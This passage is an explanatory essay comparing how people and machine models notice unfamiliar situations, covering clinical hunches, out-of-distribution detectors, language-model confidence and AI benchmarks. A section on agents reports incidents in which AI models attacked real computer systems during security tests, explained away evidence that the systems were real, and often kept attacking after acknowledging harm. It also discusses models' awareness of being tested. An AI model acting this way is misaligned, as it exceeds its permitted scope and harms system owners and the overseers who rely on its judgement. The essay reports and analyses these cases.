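The Spanish and Flemish alarms were right about equally often, 12% and 11% of the time, although the Flemish ones were eight times stronger as evidence. Serious disease was much more common among the Spanish adults, which offset the weaker evidence. We can therefore learn little about someone's skill from how often their hunches come true unless we also know how common the problem is.

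Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain some of the gap between nurses and family doctors. A ward nurse usually finds out within a day whether a patient got worse, while a family doctor may wait months to learn whether a tired patient had cancer. But the studies also covered different illnesses and patients, so feedback is only one possible reason.

### Looking straight at the gorilla

In all these studies, people could form an impression of the whole patient. They can do much worse when they concentrate on one thing.

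In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small lumps called nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else. Untrained people found far fewer nodules, and none of them saw the gorilla.

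Radiologists have no medical reason to look for gorillas, so missing one could be harmless or even efficient. *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested them with a real disease. Fifty radiologists checked scans for lung cancer, and two-thirds missed a nine-centimetre breast tumour in the last scan. Of another 30 who were asked to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. More experienced radiologists were no less likely to miss the tumour. What the radiologists noticed depended on what they were asked to look for, much as the nurse who was scanning the ward for trouble noticed a sick baby while her trainee was recording temperatures.

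Radiologists know what a breast tumour looks like, so this situation was familiar to them. It shows that having the right pattern in memory isn't enough if the task directs attention elsewhere, and people are unlikely to be better at noticing something truly new.

### Held by the first good answer

A familiar answer can also keep people from finding a better one. The psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players positions that could be won by either a well-known five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. Many players found only the familiar solution, though they could find the shorter one when a small change to the board ruled the familiar one out. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), the researchers estimate that the familiar solution reduced players to about the level of people three standard deviations weaker. The very best players were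 the least affected, so expertise offers some protection.

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), by the same researchers, tracked chess players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first, because the idea they already had was directing their attention without their knowing it.

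In such a position the familiar solution works, so no expectation fails and the player has no reason to feel that anything is missing. The fire captain was lucky that the fire kept behaving in ways he didn't expect.

Doctors can get stuck in the same way on a first diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that the most common fault in reasoning was to stop considering alternatives after finding a plausible diagnosis. Because the review covered only errors, it can't show how often stopping early does no harm. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) included patients regardless of outcome. It examined the records of 108,019 patients with heart failure who had come to American veterans' emergency departments short of breath, which can be a symptom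 of heart failure or of a blood clot in the lungs.

For about 4% of these patients, the note written on arrival, before the doctor saw them, mentioned heart failure. Doctors tested 13% of all the patients for a clot, but the rate was 4.6 percentage points lower when the note mentioned heart failure. When they did test these patients, they took about 15 minutes longer. Yet patients whose notes mentioned heart failure eventually turned out to have clots about as often as the others, so a lower risk doesn't seem to explain the difference.

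A doctor may even follow a diagnosis despite feeling uneasy about the patient. In the Flemish study, the doctors at first sent home nine of the 21 children with serious infections, and they had recorded a gut feeling about four of those nine. Their working diagnoses for the four included an asthma attack and a viral infection, but three of the children had pneumonia. The records don't show why the doctors set the feeling aside, but it is easier to act on a specific diagnosis than on a vague worry.

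### When to act on a hunch

How much a hunch should change depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. If the probability of trouble after the hunch is $p$, acting on it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\text{benefit of acting if the hunch is right}}{\text{cost of acting if it is wrong}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a Flemish child with a reassuring examination, $p$ is about 4%, so the benefit has to be at least 22 times the downside. Risky treatment might not meet this threshold, but a second examination easily does, because it takes a few minutes and could save the child's life. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor with such a feeling examine the child fully, seek advice from someone more experienced, and tell the parents which signs should bring them back. They warn that if inexperienced doctors referred every child they had a feeling about, many could go to the emergency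 department unnecessarily.

An unexplained hunch should usually prompt a check of this kind. It should change the decision when there is no time to check and ignoring a correct warning would be far worse than acting on a false one. The fire captain's order to leave was justified on these grounds even if most such feelings are wrong, because staying might kill several people, whereas leaving on a false alarm might mean losing part of a house. A hunch in favour of something drastic or irreversible needs independent support before anyone acts on it, especially if the person has had little feedback on similar judgements.

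A lack of unease is a much weaker reason to act than unease is. When the Flemish doctors had no gut feeling after a reassuring examination, the risk of serious infection fell only from 0.18% to 0.12%. A doctor who already has a reason to order a test shouldn't cancel it because the patient seems fine.

Hunches also have to reach someone who can act on them. In the studies that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, some family doctors left their gut feelings out of referral letters, and specialists turned down other doctors' referrals for lack of clinical evidence. When nurses at the Mayo Clinic gave the highest worry rating, the clinician they called came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

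A record of one doctor's hunches would help colleagues decide how seriously to take them, but it would build up very slowly. At the Flemish rates, a doctor sees about 185 acutely ill children for each one with a serious infection. Among children whose examinations are reassuring, the doctor sees about 560 for each one with a serious infection. A practice or hospital would have to pool its doctors' records to learn how good their hunches are.

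## How machine models register unfamiliar inputs

A doctor who can't name a child's illness can still record that something seems wrong. An ordinary classifier has no such option. Its designers give it a fixed list of categories, it computes a score for each one, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score for category $k$ and $p_k$ is that category's share. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks gives an image scores of 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets 148.4 out of 152.1, or 97.6%. The three shares add up to 100% even if the photograph shows an aeroplane, because the list has no category for "none of these".

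Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because the shares depend only on the gaps between them. An image with scores of 1, −3 and −4 gets the same 97.6% for "cat", although it matched every category less well.

### Confidence far from the training data

Doubling every number in the input puts it twice as far along the same direction. If the scores double too, to 10, 2 and 0, the top category now gets 99.96%. The network's confidence has risen even though the input is further from anything in the training data.

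Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in general for a very common type of network, whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes at a constant rate along any straight line. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, so the top category's share approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction and needs only a mild condition on the network.

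It doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on real images. The table gives the average confidence of a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes. The last column is for a second network, which they also trained to spread its confidence evenly across the ten kinds when shown random noise.

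| Images shown | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 76% | 76% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |

The ordinary network was 83% confident, on average, about images that showed nothing. With the extra training, average confidence on these images fell to 10%, an even split among ten categories. The training also helped a lot with house numbers, but it made no difference with photographs of other objects, which look the most like what the network had learned.

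This overconfidence comes from the design of the network, and other designs avoid it. Hein and colleagues also proved that if the scores depend on how close an input is to particular training examples and fade with distance, the shares become nearly equal far from the data.

### Four detectors

Researchers have tried to make ordinary networks flag unfamiliar inputs by computing a number that should be different for those inputs and raising an alarm when it passes a threshold. They usually score these detectors on the same scale as the radiologists' glimpses of mammograms, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

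The simplest detector flags an input when the share of the top category, $\max_k p_k$, is low. This catches inputs that fall between two categories. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that being unsure which category an image belongs to is different from suspecting that it belongs to none. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, show several things at once, so a network may split its shares between labels even when the photograph is of a familiar kind. Detectors of this type scored only about 0.6 at telling such photographs from new kinds of object. They also did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, about which the network was as confident as about familiar images.

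The energy score goes back to the raw scores and recovers what softmax threw away:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

This detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. The image with scores of 5, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −5, while the one with 1, −3 and −4 has an energy of about −1, so the detector can tell them apart. But it fails on the input that was twice as far away, because that input's energy of −10 makes it look more familiar than the original. In tests on 14 networks, Li and colleagues set detectors based on the scores or shares, including this one, to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images.

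A third approach measures distance. Just before computing its scores, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. If $z$ is that list, $\mu_k$ is the average list for category $k$, and $\Sigma$ records how the features normally vary together, then the distance to the nearest category is

$$D = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

The distance detector gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that rarely varies. It can catch an odd input even when the network is confident about it, but only if the network has learned features that reveal the oddity. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The detector scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell a cat from a dog. Similarly, the trainee nurse had no reason to treat the baby's mottled skin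 as important.

The last detector compares several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. If $H$ measures how spread out a set of percentages is, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ models' percentages, then

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two models each give an image a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. Their average prediction has a spread of 1 bit, and so does each model's own prediction, so the disagreement is zero. If instead one model gives "cat" a 99% chance and the other gives "dog" a 99% chance, the average still has a spread of 1 bit, but each model's spread is only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. Both images are hard to label, but only for the second do models trained on the same data make different predictions, which suggests that the data didn't determine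 the label.

Models can also all make the same mistake, and this gets more likely as the training data grows, because the models then converge on much the same rule. Li and colleagues tested a closely related method that keeps a range of plausible settings for the final layer of a single network. It got worse at detecting new kinds of object as they trained it on more examples of the familiar kinds.

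### Why a detector tuned on one novelty fails on another

One remedy is to add a category for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

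Choosing better features has the same problem. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar images from one particular set of new ones improved the distance detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made the detector worse on others, such as textures or photographs of wildlife, so choosing them well requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

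The underlying difficulty is the one that latent-cause models of the mind also have to deal with. To decide whether an input $x$ is of a new kind, a detector needs the ratio

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{new kind})}{P(x \mid \text{known kinds})}$$

and the training data gives information only about the bottom half. In Gershman and colleagues' model of the mind, the top half is a vague guess that treats every observation as equally likely. That works tolerably for a gauge with ten readings. For images it is a poor guess, because almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and the new things a camera meets are nearly always other objects.

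Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar, and that no small fix will correct this. Their argument is convincing for new inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, but it counts less against these detectors when the difference is large. In Hein and colleagues' tests, a network trained on handwritten digits could tell them from grey photographs with a score of 0.996, using only the probability it gave its top category. Networks trained on many more kinds of image also do better, because they have learned more features. Even with the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, however, some errors remained that no detector using its features could have removed.

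Detecting a difference is also not always useful. A scan from a new hospital's machine may look different from the training scans but still show a tumour that the model can find. This is a distribution shift, but the situation isn't unfamiliar, because a learned pattern still fits. Training a network to be unsure about strange images can make it less accurate in such cases. In Li and colleagues' tests, this training cut accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by over 10%.

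### What language models can report

A language model can write "I don't know" if its training has made that a likely reply, and it can also state how confident it is. However, it generates these statements the same way as the rest of its answer, and it may have learned to sound sure or modest regardless of whether it is right.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 500 questions from each of three collections. They tried several ways of asking the models how confident they were and compared asking once with asking five times and combining the results. The table shows the chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than an incorrect one, averaged over models and collections.

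| What the model had to give | Asked once | Asked five times |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning, an answer and a confidence figure | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two candidate answers with a figure for each | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Several candidates plus "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| An answer with its confidence in words, such as "fairly sure" | 0.70 | 0.79 |

These figures measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. The smallest of the four models got only 26% of the questions right in one difficult collection, and its stated confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, got 96% right in an easier collection, and its confidence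 was off by only one point. Yet the small model's confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better (0.73 against 0.68). A model that is nearly always right can be well calibrated if its stated confidence is about 96% for every answer, but that confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

Making the small model divide 100% among several candidate answers and "none of the above" reduced its error on the difficult questions from 64 points to 20. This may have worked because the model had to compare its answer with alternatives. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question five times worsened its calibration on the easy questions, because a few stray answers lowered its confidence when it was usually right.

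Stated confidence seems to be even less reliable in models that also take images. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 80.7% of the usable replies gave the maximum confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong, and larger models didn't solve the problem. Abstention, or declining to answer, depended heavily on the model. Small, older models rarely abstained. On one set of science questions, a small model scored 15.9 when given the option to abstain, while a much larger one scored 91.4. A model can therefore be quite good at declining to answer but poor at stating its confidence as a number.

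Another approach ignores what the model reports about itself and looks at whether it gives the same answer repeatedly. The wording will vary, so researchers first group answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, one of the measures used in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), is then

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \log_2 P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. If all of five equally likely answers name the same city, the entropy is zero. If two name one city, two another and one a third, it is about 1.5 bits. In the study of image-and-text models, a relative of this measure separated right from wrong answers best for 11 of 12 models.

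Agreement among a model's answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If its training data repeated a false date, all five answers may contain that date. Another model may not make the same mistake, and Wang and Zhang cite evidence that comparing the answer with another model's adds useful information, even when the other model is weaker.

Researchers can also analyse a model's activations, the numbers passing through it as it produces an answer, using methods described in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026). Typically, they collect activations from questions whose answers they know, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether the model is right. A probe doesn't depend on how the model has learned to describe itself. But because it is a trained classifier, it could fail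 on questions unlike those it learned from, as the image detectors do. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models online usually don't allow.

### Confidence over a long task

Models now often work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running programs, searching for information and reading the results. Confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed, because it doesn't show whether errors tend to occur together. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 36%. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of attempts at the task, the chance is 95%.

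Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors did tend to occur together. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The agents were also overconfident late in long tasks, but averaging over all stages hid this. An agent that misreads its situation early will base its later steps on that mistake, and its own earlier output becomes part of the evidence it works from.

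### Agents that misjudge their surroundings

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a sincere misunderstanding, but after looking more closely it concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real.

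In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model that had not seen the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but it explained them away in the middle of the task. Operators of nuclear plants and steel mills have explained away evidence in much the same way, and the person who saw what was happening had often just come in.

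Misjudgement may not be the whole explanation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar pattern in a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Better detection wouldn't have been enough in such cases, because the model already answered correctly when asked directly.

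There is also evidence that models often register inputs as possible tests. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures for a recent model. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's activations linked an awareness of being tested to a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

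A model that suspects a test during a test is right, but how informative its suspicion is also depends on how often it suspects a test during real work. If a model suspected a test in 80% of tests and 40% of real tasks, its suspicion would be only twice as likely in a test as in real work, a likelihood ratio of 2. The break-ins were false alarms, in which a model mistook a real system for a test. The two sets of findings may therefore be less opposed than they look, because a model biased towards suspecting a test would be good at recognising tests but prone to mistakes like these. However, the findings involve different models and situations, and Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning.

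### How this compares with people

People, like machines, use learned patterns to recognise when something is new. The expert nurse, the chess master and the fire captain all relied on such patterns. People who lack the right pattern, or are attending to something else, miss new things just as networks do. For example, most of the radiologists who failed to report the gorilla had looked straight at it.

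One difference is that people have broader experience than narrow classifiers. A person asked to sort pictures into aeroplanes, cats and trucks would notice a dog at once, because they have been seeing dogs since childhood. Li and colleagues' network was trained on only the three categories. This human advantage shrinks or disappears with a large model trained on much of the internet. Such a model may have been trained on descriptions of far more rare diseases than any one doctor has met, although it hasn't had a nurse's years of feedback on particular babies.

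People and machine models also receive different signals. The fire captain could feel and hear the fire, and see how it responded to water. An image classifier gets one picture and doesn't predict what should come next, so it has no expectation that events could contradict. Agents are more like the captain because they can try something and observe the result. One of Anthropic's models spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It first concluded, wrongly, that it was on a copy of the entire internet, but later corrected this and stopped the attack it was carrying out. When Anthropic reran the task from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

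People also often know things about a case that nobody has entered into the system, such as a parent's remark that this illness is different from the last one. A detector can't flag a fact that never reaches the model. If the man's broken leg isn't in the data, for example, every method described here would classify the input as familiar.

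## People and machines compared on cases unlike past data

Whether to follow a person or a model in an unusual case depends on which is more accurate in such cases, because a person who senses that something is odd can still be wrong and a model can be right without giving any warning. Researchers have compared people and machines on distorted pictures, puzzles with no instructions, record-breaking storms and company forecasts. The results date quickly, and one large lead that people held in March 2026 had disappeared by September.

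### Distorted pictures

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, altered photographs in twelve ways, such as blurring them, rotating them or adding static. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, bottle or truck. Only three to six people took part in each experiment, but the participants made 82,880 judgements across all the experiments. Three well-known neural networks trained on ordinary photographs did the same task.

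People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate on the other ten distortions, by a larger margin on seven of them. As the pictures became more distorted, people's answers stayed spread across the 16 categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few, with one network labelling nearly every picture with heavy static a bottle.

Training the networks on distorted pictures helped only with the type of distortion used in training. A network could outperform people on that type and still do very badly on others. For example, a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white dots did no better than chance on pictures with grey static, although the two distortions look much alike to a person.

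*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and others, 2021) reported that the best networks had largely caught up with people on distorted pictures. But newer networks learn from huge collections of web images, and Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* (2025) that these contain plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. The networks may have caught up because the old distortions were no longer new to them. The team therefore designed six distortions that are very rare online and compared 19 students with 58 vision models. The students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and made 11,400 judgements.

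The table compares the best student with the best model on each distortion. It also gives the accuracy of one large network before and after training on the distortions. That network got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right.

| Distortion | Network before training on it | Network after | Best student against best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers pasted over the picture | 25% | 67% | Model far ahead |
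| Overlapping shapes on top | 64% | 90% | Model far ahead |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 88% | 98% | Model far ahead |
| Mosaic made of other pictures | 45% | 81% | About equal |
| Digital glitches | 70% | 97% | About equal |
| Picture redrawn as bent vertical lines | 51% | 94% | About equal, student ahead at the strongest level |

The large gains from training suggest that the distortions were new to this network. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best student on almost every distortion. Picking the best of 58 models for each distortion somewhat overstates the machines' performance, because a hospital or carmaker has to choose one model in advance. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures, and the models probably used cues that people ignore, such as the background.

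These experiments involve distribution shift, but learned patterns still fit, because a dog covered in stickers is still a dog. Everyone also knew that the answer was one of 16 categories. The experiments therefore show that people no longer outperform models at recognising familiar things through new kinds of interference. They don't test whether a person or a model would notice something that belonged to none of the 16 categories.

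### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to a truly unfamiliar situation, because the solver has to work out the rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. The second version, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version.

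The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, has up to five keys and an undo button, and may also be able to click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

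$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an AI that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score about 7%.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. The foundation kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished, which is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. An ordinary person might still fail many of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, so it describes a typical successful player.

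People have also been tested on the first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study in which 316 people made over 1,700 attempts at its 400 public evaluation puzzles. The designers chose material for all three versions that was "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A human lead is therefore partly a result of that choice, which also makes a good machine result more informative.

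Machines now do very well. In public contests, the best entry solved about 20% of the first version's hidden puzzles in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. On the second version, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. Scores on the games rose faster still:

| When in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Model keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
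| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March score means the best model rarely made progress. An AI could get the 81.2% in the last row by finishing every level with about 11% more actions than the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

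The two columns of scores differ in what the model can retain. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. Some of the early gap between people and machines was therefore due to the loss of earlier information rather than an inability to deal with new things.

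The foundation has a reason to be strict about such aids. When researchers built software around Claude Opus 4.6 with particular games in mind, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill was in the software, which people had designed for games they had seen. This objection is weaker for a general memory setting. People remember what they have already tried in a game, so comparing them with a model that keeps its reasoning seems fairer.

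GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and used those rules to plan its play. Rasmussen described people reasoning in much the same way in unfamiliar situations.

A test also stops being new once models have trained on enough similar material. While solving puzzles from the second version, a Google model used the tests' number code for colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor the code. The foundation considers this strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. It believes developers may have trained models on so many practice puzzles resembling the first two versions that the models had little adapting left to do. The third version's hidden games are deliberately unlike its public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but developers had months to train models on games of the same general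 kind. Whatever the effect of this training, people no longer have a lead on any version that would justify preferring their answers. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### New proofs

Solving a puzzle whose designers know the answer is different from discovering something nobody knows. In 2026 AI also made discoveries of this second kind. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Later that year, Faisal reports, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. OpenAI also produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid.

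Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have retrieved them from their training data. Machines can therefore produce something new, as people can. But mathematics suits machines unusually well. Every relevant assumption is explicit in the problem, and a proof is right or wrong regardless of opinion, so a program can try many ideas and discard the failures. The organisers of the ARC contest similarly say that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has formalised them.

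Formalising a problem means deciding what is given and what would count as an answer. Nobody had done this for the nurse beside the incubator, and much of her achievement was realising that there was a problem at all.

Doing well on one kind of unfamiliar problem also doesn't guarantee doing well on another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on the video games in the same month that OpenAI described its mathematical results, though better memory would have raised the score considerably.

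### Storms beyond the record

In weather forecasting, the input contains most of the relevant facts because measurements of the atmosphere cover the whole globe. But AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, which may include nothing like the event being forecast. A record-breaking storm, for example, is stronger than the ones they learned from.

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on past weather without the strongest tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5), then tested them on Category 5 storms. The version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean could not forecast these storms accurately. It forecast ordinary weather as well as the other versions did, so its average accuracy did not reveal the problem. When the researchers removed strong cyclones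 from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

The model couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, but it could apply what it had learned in one place to another. This matters because many events that people call unprecedented have happened before in other places. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was the strongest storm ever to hit the island, though other places had had storms like it. Forecasts were uncertain in the days before it arrived, but Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), a report on the rise of AI forecasting, credits one model with getting the storm exactly right.

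AI did even better the following year. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Up to early September, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, and had predicted their strength about as accurately as the official forecasts. It was the second season in a row that the model had beaten them. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model can give up to an extra day of warning.

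This is a strong result, because the official forecasters are experienced people who can consult many models. But most storms in a seasonal average behave like earlier ones, so the average can hide failures on the few that don't. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found such failures in an earlier AI model, Pangu-Weather. From 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than traditional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics, but it did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

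Newer models have probably reduced the problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (2026) tested three leading ones on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by more near cyclones than across the globe. However, the range of storm strengths they predicted stayed close to the range in the reconstruction of past weather they were trained on, even after further training on other data. This would be a weakness in a storm stronger than any in the record.

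Physics-based models beat AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather extremes, according to a 2026 paper by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites. So even where AI does worse, the better forecast comes from another machine. The laws of physics apply to the strongest storm as much as to a mild one, so a model built on them doesn't need past examples of storms that strong. People discovered those laws, but that doesn't make a forecaster's intuition about a record storm more reliable.

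### Companies that are hard to read

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company reports, industry trends and economic indicators, and compared its predictions of stock returns with those of professional analysts. Some of the facts relevant to this task are hard to put into a database.

The AI beat most of the analysts, but probably by a modest margin. A version that also used the analysts' own forecasts did better than the AI alone in most years, and it beat only 57.8% of their forecasts, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). The AI was strongest when there was a great deal of public information.

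People did better than the AI with companies in financial distress and with companies whose value lay largely in intangible assets, such as patents or a brand. Cao and colleagues attribute this to institutional knowledge, meaning an understanding of how a company and its industry work. For instance, an analyst may have a good idea whether lenders will give a struggling company more time, even when this can't be determined from its accounts. Companies near collapse are also rarer than healthy ones, so the AI may have had fewer examples to learn from. The study's categories of company are too broad to separate these two explanations.

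Cao and colleagues first released the study in 2021, before today's language models, which can read news, interviews and court filings as well as figures. Analysts whose employers had invested in AI also caught up with the machine when new kinds of data became available. People may still do better with distressed companies, but we can't assume the gap is as large as it was.

### Clear rules and missing facts

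A game or a mathematical problem can be entirely new and still contain everything needed to solve it, because a player can press a key and see what happens, and a mathematician can check each step. For such problems, the results from 2026 give no general reason to prefer a person's answer to that of the best models.

The man with the broken leg is a different problem, because a far more capable model with the same inputs would make the same mistake as the formula. Better reasoning helps only if the missing fact leaves some trace in the data. The case for following a person's judgement is strongest here, because the person may know something that is missing from the model's inputs.

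That advantage belongs to whoever has the fact, and it can disappear when somebody adds a sensor or types the fact in. An AI agent can also request missing information or look it up. Often the model has the advantage, since it may have been given the patient's whole history when the doctor has read only one page of it.

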